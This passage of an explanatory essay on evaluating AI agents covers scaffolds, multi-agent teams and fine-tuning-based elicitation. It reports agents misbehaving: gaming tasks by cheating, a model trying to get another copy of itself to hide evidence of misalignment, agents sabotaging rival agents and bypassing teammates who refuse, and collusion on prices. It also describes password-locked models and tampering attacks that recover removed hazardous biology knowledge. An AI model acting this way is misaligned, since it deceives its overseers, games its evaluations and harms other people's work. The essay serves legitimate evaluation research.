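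The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model, the scaffold and the tasks were the same. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the agent's capability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

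The result also shows that capability and propensity are hard to measure separately. Evaluators who test capability assume that the agent is trying to do the task as they intended. If the agent tends to look for shortcuts instead, its score partly reflects that tendency and the number of shortcuts in the environment. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

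An agent can exploit a flaw only if its environment has one. An evaluator could describe a flawed test in a questionnaire and ask the model whether it would exploit it, but this covers only flaws the evaluator already knows about. An agent working in a real environment can find others. Cheating is therefore a better case for step 4 than refusal is, because evaluators usually have to run the agent to learn which flaws it can find.

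A coupled test can also miss misconduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. OpenAI had told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

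### A large study that found small average effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the most extensive test so far of whether scaffolds change scores on safety benchmarks, and its results suggest that they don't always do so. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis in advance and collected 60,112 scored responses from six models. The questions came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, common misconceptions, *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

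Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, called multi-agent, one copy of the model answered, a second copy criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call, and combined the answers in a final call.

| Configuration | Safe responses | Difference from direct answers |
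|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Gringras decided beforehand to treat average differences of less than 2 points as practically equivalent. The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds met this standard because their confidence intervals fell entirely within that margin. This is stronger evidence of equivalence than failing to find a difference, which can mean that a study was too small.

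Map-reduce lowered the safety score by 7.3 points, or about one response in 14. Much of the loss came from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model usually left out the options when it split a question into parts. The separate calls then answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options that weren't in their prompts.

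To test this explanation, Gringras restored the options to every call on 200 of the questions. This recovered 91 percent of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, 63 percent for Mistral Large 2 and 40 percent for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The missing options therefore explain much of the loss in some models, but not all of it. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without that model, the average loss from map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

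Some scores on the bias benchmark fell because the models had become too cautious rather than more biased. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls constant and varied the strength of the scaffold's instructions to look for bias. With the strongest instructions, accuracy fell in all six models, by between 2 and 22 points. On questions where the passage gave the answer, the share of responses that said the answer was unknown rose from 9 to 32 percent, and the benchmark counts those responses as wrong. With minimal instructions, accuracy changed by less than 4 points, so the wording of the scaffold mattered more than the number of calls.

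### What the averages hide

According to Gringras, the type of scaffold explains only 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1 percent. The first figure is a poor measure of the scaffold's practical importance. The four rates in the table have a variance of about 0.00086, while a yes-or-no outcome with an average rate of 73.7 percent has a variance of $0.737 \times 0.263$, or about 0.194. The ratio is about 0.4 percent, close to Gringras's figure, even though one of the scaffolds made one more response in every 14 unsafe. If one configuration scored 55 percent and the other three scored 75, the scaffold would still explain less than 4 percent of the variance. Most of the variation in such data comes from differences between individual questions and models.

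The 0.5 percent also covers only average effects, in which opposite changes in different models cancel out. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent on the same questions. The average change across five models was 0.4 points.

Effects on different benchmarks also cancelled out in the average. The multi-agent scaffold raised the score on questions about common misconceptions by 4.1 points, but it reduced accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on bias questions where the passage gave the answer. When Gringras checked each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the standard for equivalence. A developer who deploys one model for one purpose cannot rely on the average, and Gringras concludes that evaluators should test each configuration.

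Gringras used a language model to judge whether responses were refusals. A simpler program that searched for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The format of the questions also affected the results, more than most scaffolds did. On matched sycophancy questions, models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7 percent of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3 percent of the time in open-ended form. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because an answer key marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others.

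### Whether answering inside a scaffold is acting

Gringras's experiment gave the models very little chance to act. The ReAct scaffold had a calculator, a notepad and a program that searched the text of the question. None of these could change anything outside the model's context, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with usable records contained a tool call. Gringras compares this scaffold to a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. The other two scaffolds only passed text between calls to the same model.

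Gringras varied the scaffold's program ($H$ in the agent-loop equations) but gave the model no environment that its actions could change. The experiment therefore tests two of the four ways scaffold-generalization can fail: through inputs and through internal processing. It cannot test the effects of new kinds of output or continued interaction with an environment, because every run ended in an answer to a question.

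Gringras's results apply directly when the answer itself is the harm, as when a company uses map-reduce to answer customers' questions and gives them sycophantic answers. The results are much weaker evidence about an agent that can transfer money or delete files. Gringras did not test more serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or deception by the model, and leaves open whether scaffolds affect those risks in the same way.

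Comparing Gupta and colleagues' results with Gringras's suggests that the gap between chat and action may depend more on access to tools that can do harm than on the complexity of the scaffold. Gupta and colleagues used a simpler scaffold than any of Gringras's three, but it offered such tools, and models made unsafe tool calls after 10 to 52 percent of their refusals. Gringras's scaffolds offered no harmful tools, and two of them hardly changed the average score.

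The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models, most of them small, on explicitly harmful requests. Gringras tested six large models from leading developers, and only 125 of the 2,617 questions were requests that a model should refuse. A direct test would give the same models the same harmful requests with a simple and an elaborate scaffold, each with and without tools that could do harm. If the tools are responsible, adding them should increase unsafe behaviour with either scaffold, and using the more elaborate scaffold without them should make little difference.

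## When people or other agents are part of the environment

A person or another agent may respond differently to the same message each time, because both remember the exchange so far and adjust their replies to it, whereas a shell responds to a command in the same way as long as the files have not changed. Each side adapts to the other, much as the simulated robots did when they found each other by sound. Among language model agents, these systems are therefore the closest match to the coupled pairs that motivated the argument.

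### People who ask a model for medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. One group of participants used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, one used Command R+, and a control group could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Each participant handled one or two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

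When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group, who worked without a model, chose the right course about as often as the people using one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

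Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2 percent of the time when it had the full scenario, but in only 67.0 percent of its conversations with users. The other two models showed similar drops. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user began by giving only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user supplied more later.

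Participants then failed to use much of what the models told them. Even if every correct answer came from the model, participants reported a relevant condition after only about half of the conversations that mentioned one. On average, 34.0 percent of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 38.7 percent of those in participants' final answers, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

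The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and participants in naming conditions, because an answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The scoring cannot explain the gap in choosing a course of action, because everyone gave a single answer. GPT-4o alone chose correctly 64.7 percent of the time, well above any group of participants, but Llama 3's lead over its users was too small to rule out chance.

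The trial shows that the setting matters, but it does not show that mutual adjustment produced a new kind of behaviour. Accuracy would fall even in a two-message exchange if the user asked an incomplete question and then ignored the advice. The models also date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer models' better scores will lead to better results for their users.

### Exams and simulated patients

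Neither of two simpler tests predicted these results. In the first, Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

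The researchers also replaced each participant with a language model instructed to act as the patient. This was a coupled evaluation, but it was still misleading. The simulated patients outperformed the real participants on both tasks, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3 percent. They also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course or all chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions had no detectable relationship to that of real people, and their choices of action had only a weak one.

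A coupled test can fail if the simulated user behaves differently from real users. A language model playing a patient, given the full scenario, may report the symptoms more completely than a person would, which would hide one of the main problems, that people leave symptoms out. An evaluator could expose that problem without a live partner by giving the tested model opening messages written by real users, but this would not show whether users act on the replies.

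### A guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether a group of agents can have properties that its members lack. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

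Agents that all reason alike can get stuck. Suppose ten agents must each guess a number so that their guesses add up to 254. If they all guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all then guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl measured coordination with *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. Let $V_t$ be the group's total error in round $t$, and let $X_{k,t}$ be the difference between agent $k$'s guess and an equal share of the target. One of the measures is

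$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

A positive value means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up. For example, suppose two agents each toss a coin, the group's state is whether the coins match, and that state carries over to the next round. Neither coin alone predicts the next state, but the two together determine it, so $S = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ bit. If both agents always make the same choice and that choice determines the next state, $S = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ bit. The measure can therefore miss coordination among agents that duplicate each other.

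Riedl tried three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave every agent a persona with an occupation and personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. After a correction for statistical bias, the typical value of $S$ was above zero with all three prompts. The result also held against a baseline without synergy between agents. This comparison matters because one might expect positive values in a game where the feedback depends on the total.

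The evidence comes from pooling many groups. Individually, only about 3.5 percent of groups passed the usual 5 percent significance threshold, no more than chance would produce, so an evaluator could not use this test to certify that a particular group was coordinating.

The prompts changed how the agents coordinated. When the agents were told to think about the others, the guesses of three agents together clearly helped predict the group's next error, and the agents settled into more distinct roles. The guesses were almost no help when the agents were given the rules alone or personas. But even with the instruction to think about the others, adding a third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction, so an investigator could have detected this coordination by studying the agents two at a time.

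Better coordination did not produce a significantly higher success rate for GPT-4.1. Each extra member also lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent, so the odds for a group of 15 were about 37 percent of those for a group of three. A single agent could solve the same problem by repeatedly halving the range of possible numbers. Riedl's groups thus had a property that none of their members had, but it did not let them do anything a single agent couldn't.

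### Teams compared with the same model alone

A group can also fail at something each of its members can do. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. Together they had all the facts they needed, but the facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of trials, but groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent, which is worse than chance. A test that gave one agent all the facts would have shown almost no difference between the models.

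Teams may also be less ethical than their members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with organisations in which copies of the same model held different roles. Ten of the 12 tasks were consulting briefs based on cases where US agencies had taken action against companies, and the other two were software projects. On average, the organisations achieved more of the business goal but followed the developer's published guidelines less closely. For Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points higher when refusals were excluded. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal found the same gap.

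The transcripts suggest one reason is that when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. If agents always bypass those who refuse, the organisation refuses only when all its members do. Five agents that each independently refused half the time would all refuse only about 3 percent of the time. Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so the real figure would be higher. An evaluator who already knew that agents bypass those who refuse could make this estimate from tests of one model, but Shen and colleagues learned about the bypassing by watching the organisations work.

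Some other gaps between teams and single agents have more ordinary causes. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single agent that serves everyone. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, against 64 percent for the single agent. In group food orders and bookings, agents often committed the group before reading another agent's request. That agent had sent the request in at least 94 percent of cases, but it had reached the committing agent's context in only 47 to 67 percent.

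Paliskara and colleagues then blocked agents from checking out while they had unread messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this rule, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent of those they reran without it. Much of the failure therefore came from how the scaffold delivered messages. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents also did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. CooperBench's website gives a 25 percent success rate for pairs, roughly half the rate for single agents.

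Such problems can depend heavily on the setting. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's largest published team, in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using material from an earlier proof. In early attempts at that earlier proof, agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively until Anthropic moved them to a platform that recorded which statements remained to be proved. Later, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine needed a restart or never finished because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine avoided this. Only a team can stop collaborating, but a single agent can also lose track of a long project, and an overloaded machine is little evidence of how agents influence one another.

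### Conflict, collusion and coincidence

Conflicts between agents give stronger evidence of group-level behaviour. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and shutting down each other's programs. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. An evaluator might provoke the first act of sabotage with a script that keeps undoing one agent's work, but could not test for a truce this way because the script would not negotiate.

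Collusion also requires more than one agent. In a simulated market where each agent was told to maximise its own profit, sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Other patterns look collective but can arise without the agents influencing each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their shared code the same name. They had all started at once with the same model and similar instructions, so an evaluator could probably have predicted the clash by asking one copy of the model the same question 30 times.

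Apparent gains from teamwork also need careful interpretation. A coordinated team of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, they found a similar number of vulnerabilities per token. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a clearer gain, in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board, but a single agent might have done as well with the same exploits in its prompt.

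### Why an adaptive partner is hard to test

Fixing a partner's behaviour stops it from responding to the agent, just as replacing a simulated robot's partner with a recording did. Anthropic did this deliberately in a test of whether agents can detect lies. Four scripted scouts reported on conditions such as the speed of a route, and one of them lied at a set rate. Every model faced the same liar, so the results were easy to compare. Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent accuracy as the lying increased, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. But the scripted liar could not change its story when an agent stopped believing it.

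If the partner is another AI agent, the evaluator can fix its weights and scaffold and still let it respond. The partner's context and memory become part of the environment's state $e_t$ in the equations for the agent loop, and how it responds becomes part of the rule $T$. The evaluator can reset both agents and run the test again, with each still responding to the other. But the result applies only to that partner, and the number of possible teams grows quickly with the number of models. Even if all the models use the same scaffold, five can form 70 teams of four and ten can form 715, counting teams that include the same model more than once.

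Evaluators cannot reset people. Someone who has heard the diagnosis cannot attempt the same scenario afresh, so evaluators have to recruit new participants for each trial and average over the differences between them. People also do things that evaluators would not think to script. One of Bean and colleagues' participants apparently withheld information on purpose and later used it to check the model's suggestions. Over months of use, many people may learn what to tell a model and when to doubt it, so even a well-run trial with new users may not predict how those users will do a year later.

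## What tests of the model alone can still establish

Trials with people or other agents are slow to repeat, and each result applies to one arrangement of model, scaffold and partners. Even without partners, the number of arrangements grows quickly. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, opened in October 2025 with 50 agents. Over the next three and a half months it gained 51 more, built on 17 types of scaffold that none of the first 50 had used.

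No evaluator can keep up with every change to the tools and scaffolds around a model, but the weights stay the same until the developer trains the model again, and every agent built on the model uses them. A developer who publishes the weights cannot take them back, and cannot know what scaffolds other people will write for them. There is therefore a good case for testing the model alone when deciding whether to release its weights.

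### Cheap tests that help find a cause

A written question needs one reply, while an agent's task may need dozens, each with a longer history to process than the last. Ndzomga found that running one agent once on the 50 software repairs in HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163. The most expensive run on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost $2,829.

Tests of the model alone are cheap to run, so they can include more questions, which makes their scores more precise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 customer-service tasks. The agent completed 73 percent of the tasks in one run and 87 percent when the researchers repeated the test. A score of 73 percent has a standard error of about 11 points with 15 tasks and would have one of about 1 point with 1,500 questions.

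Tests of the model alone also help explain failures. Suppose an agent reports the wrong total for a spreadsheet column. The evaluator can paste the column into a prompt and ask the model for the total. If the model gets it right, the agent probably went wrong in finding or reading the file, but if the model gets it wrong, better file access won't help. Burnell and colleagues recommend tests that isolate single mental abilities for this reason, and they warn that tools can make the results harder to interpret. If evaluators allow tools, they should give the same ones to the people whose scores they use for comparison.

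But Burnell and colleagues also expect isolating the model to become less practical, as well as less informative. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and the components may not be separable. A user who asks a commercial service a question may not be able to tell whether it ran a search before replying. Testing the model alone is therefore easier for its developer, or anyone else who has the weights, than for outside evaluators of a commercial service.

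### Forecasting agents from chat ratings

If simple tests predicted how well agents perform, evaluators could skip many of the expensive ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to forecast agents' scores from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The forecast has two steps,

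$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f),$$

where $x$ is a release date, $z$ is the rating of the best models at that date, and $y$ is an agent's success rate. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps the success rate between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to past results.

Pimpale and colleagues checked the method on data from 38 models, using earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. The typical error for the best models was about 9.5 percentage points. The six benchmarks were sets of written problems, such as mathematics and science questions, so the check shows that one simple measure can predict others, but not that it can predict how agents perform.

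For agents, the scaffold made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' own scaffold, which had a shell, a Python interpreter, a file editor and brief instructions for the benchmark, but no extra computing. It solved 62.2 percent in the best public scaffold known to use the same model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026: 54 percent for agents with little elicitation and 87 percent for agents with the best public scaffolds. They expected agents with the best scaffolds to reach 90 percent around March 2026 and agents with the simple scaffold to reach it 22 months later, in January 2028.

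The same chat rating leads to both forecasts, so forecasting also requires information about the scaffold. The constants $e$ and $f$ also come from agents' results. Chat ratings can therefore extend coupled evaluations to models that nobody has yet tested as agents, but they cannot fully replace those evaluations.

Actual performance could exceed even the higher forecast. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55 and 66 percent. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap was small because developers had put far less effort into scaffolds for Cybench.

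### When a ranking is enough

Ndzomga asked whether evaluators could run agents on fewer tasks and still get the same results. The study covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Its recommended method keeps only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents solved. If a share $p$ of agents solve a task, its power to distinguish between agents is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when $p$ is one half. Evaluators can't learn which agent is better from a task that every agent solves. The method removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, depending on the benchmark.

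Ndzomga checked whether shortened tests work for new scaffolds by selecting tasks using agents in some scaffolds and then predicting the full results of agents in another. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.92, and about nine in ten pairs of agents were ranked in the right order. The predicted scores were less accurate, accounting for 65 percent of the variation in actual scores, compared with 89 percent when all the agents shared a scaffold.

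Ndzomga did not test whether models keep their rank when they change scaffolds, because the short and long tests used the same runs, with each agent in its own scaffold. On the web navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga's rankings of agents in unseen scaffolds had a correlation above 0.90, while Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of model rankings at about 0.15. Both figures can be right, because Ndzomga ranked complete agents and Hardy and colleagues asked whether a model's rank would hold if the scaffold changed. Ndzomga's tests were also coupled evaluations, so they support shortening such evaluations rather than replacing them with written questions.

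*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives a small example in which models kept their order when the scaffold changed. In a scaffold that let models call tools directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73 percent of the customer-service tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o each completed 67 percent. In a ReAct scaffold, the scores were 53, 47 and 40 percent. Every model lost 20 to 27 points, but Sonnet stayed first. With only 15 tasks, the stable order could be luck, and the order can change, as it did when the two Claude Opus models swapped places on CORE-Bench.

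A ranking is enough for some decisions. A company choosing a model for its programmers needs to know which one scores highest in the scaffold they use, even if an easier set of tasks would have raised every score by 20 points. But a safety threshold depends on the score itself. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that could solve half of SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been well below the threshold in the simple scaffold and well above it in the best public one. The developer could not have determined whether the safeguards were necessary just by knowing that the model beat its rivals in both. Ndzomga likewise advises against using the shortened tests to make claims about absolute capability.

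### One success is enough, but failures are not

Let $B(M,h)$ be the success rate of model $M$ on some dangerous task in scaffold $h$, and let $c$ be the rate at which a developer would consider it dangerous. The claim that some scaffold makes the model dangerous is

$$\text{there is an } h \text{ with } B(M,h) \ge c.$$

One example proves it. To prove the opposite, an evaluator would have to show that $B(M,h)$ is below $c$ for every possible scaffold, including those that nobody has written yet. Testing $n$ scaffolds establishes only that

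$$\max_{i \le n} B(M,h_i) \;\le\; \sup_h B(M,h),$$

where the right-hand side is the most that any scaffold could achieve. The best result so far is a lower bound on the model's capability, whether it comes from a written question, an agent with a shell or a team of a thousand agents. Coupled evaluation can raise the lower bound but cannot turn it into an upper one. As Starace notes, METR treats its own time horizons as lower bounds for this reason.

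Tests of the model alone can also show that a model is dangerous, because a program that passes on a question and returns the reply is itself a very simple scaffold. If a model writes a working attack in response to a written question, the evaluator knows that it is dangerous in at least that scaffold. The model may score lower in other scaffolds, but an attacker who can choose the scaffold can avoid those. An evaluator can therefore start with cheap written questions and move on to coupled tests only if the model cannot answer them.

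Better elicitation can always raise a score, so evaluators have no obvious point at which to stop trying. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. It suggests matching the effort a motivated attacker would make, but leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

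Failures are more informative about a single fixed agent. If an agent fails 300 independent attempts at a task, an evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that its success rate on that task is below 1 percent, because an agent with a 1 percent success rate would fail all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. The same calculation does not work across scaffolds, because attackers will look for the best scaffold instead of picking one at random. A coupled evaluation can support the claim that one configured agent is safe on certain tasks, but not the claim that its model is safe in every scaffold.

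### Whether a capability belongs to a model

The claim that some scaffold makes a model dangerous is literally true of every model, because a scaffold could contain a finished attack program and run it regardless of the model's output. Evaluators therefore need a way to decide when to attribute a success to the model rather than the scaffold.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the trained network and treat everything else as *background conditions*, including the prompt, the scaffold and even the way software splits text into tokens. They say a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". By trying, they mean only that the model's output is best explained as directed at the task.

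One test of this is to change the input. If the model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes, but stay the same when the question is reworded. Suppose a user tells the model to answer 57 to any question, and then asks for 23 plus 34. The model's answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add, because it would also be 57 if the user had asked for 24 plus 34. The scaffold with the finished attack program fails this test in a similar way, because it would launch the same attack if the evaluator gave the model a different target.

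On this definition, a capability can belong to a model even if it shows only in a particular scaffold. The definition also gives a reason not to compare models in the same minimal scaffold, as ARC Prize did, because identical conditions can hold some models back more than others. Harding and Sharadin would instead compare models, each in the conditions where it does best, excluding conditions where it succeeds without trying.

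Tools make the definition harder to apply. A model that sends two numbers to a calculator and copies the result passes the test for trying, but it would be odd to say the network can add. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting the model and scaffold together as a new model when the scaffold becomes complex enough. They admit the boundary is largely a matter of convention.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, make the conditions part of the description. They define a system's *affordances* as the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access, and distinguish three kinds of capability:

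- *Contextual* capabilities are what the system can do now, with its present affordances.
- *Reachable* capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to gain others.
- *Absolute* capabilities are what it could do with any hypothetical set of affordances.

In their example, GPT-4 cannot add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator. For GPT-4 with a browser, six-digit addition is therefore a reachable capability but not a contextual one. Their definitions apply to a system, which includes prompts and databases as well as weights. Adding the manual for a hacking program to the prompt could give the system a capability that the model lacked. They therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances, even if the weights stay the same.

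Capabilities can still be properties of models. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and dissolving in water is still a property of the salt. Similarly, "this model can find such flaws when it has a shell and 10 million tokens" is a claim about the model, though it would be incomplete without the conditions. A test of the model alone measures what the model can do without tools or feedback, which is a real capability but only one of many.

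### Looking for an upper limit by changing the weights

An evaluator who cannot try every scaffold can *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a small set of examples, to see what it can be made to do. This is more drastic than adding a scaffold, but it follows the same reasoning as designing a building to bear several times its expected load. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that the result may be an approximate upper limit on what prompts alone could achieve.

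Early evidence came from models that researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. The paper also notes that abilities may be hidden in other ways when nobody has hidden them on purpose.

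Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, then tried to recover it from 65 of the resulting versions. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or internal activity. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

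One of the removal methods reduced the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 70 to 26 percent. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28 percent, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model itself raised it to 66 percent. None of the fine-tuning took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. This matters because, on Harding and Sharadin's account, fine-tuning creates a new model and is evidence about the original only if it takes little training.

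The result is a good estimate, not a guaranteed limit. When Che and colleagues used a prompt attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65 versions of the model. In the original model, which had lost no knowledge, the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, while the best attack on the weights or internal activity reached 71 percent. All 65 versions came from one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

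Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, counts an attack as successful only if it largely preserves the model's general capabilities. Without this condition, an attack could count as successful if the model agreed to harmful requests but had lost much of the skill needed to carry them out. A low score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect this damage rather than the limits of the original model.

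The most serious limitation is that Che and colleagues' biology questions did not require tools. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge already in the weights, but an agent with tools can also read a web page, learn from a failed attack or store its results in a file. The experiment therefore supports an approximate limit on what prompts can bring out, but not on what scaffolds can.

Examining the network's internal workings has a similar limitation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but cannot conclusively show that it is absent. If researchers could see that a network contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would not explain how to make a biological weapon. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues judged the available methods inadequate for such confident claims. Even if the methods improve, an agent with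 internet access might find the missing knowledge online.

OpenAI's worst-case test of the gpt-oss weights, run before their release, was partly a coupled evaluation because it gave the model tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that anyone assessing such a release should test the ways malicious users could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI let the model browse the web during its biology training, and trained it on hacking tasks in an environment where it could write and run code.

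The fine-tuned gpt-oss model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability in both areas. This ranking helped to settle whether the fine-tuned model reached the "High" threshold, because a model weaker than o3 must also be below it. But the inference depends on the evidence that o3 was below the threshold, and it assumes that nobody else can get much more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The weights are now public, so other people can keep trying with scaffolds and training methods that did not exist in 2025.

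## How to design and report a coupled evaluation

A coupled evaluation tests one setup out of many, so readers need to know which one the evaluator chose and why. The choice depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. To compare two models, the evaluator changes the model and keeps everything else the same. To advise a customer, the evaluator copies the setup the customer will use. To find out whether a model is dangerous, the evaluator searches for the setup in which the model succeeds most often.

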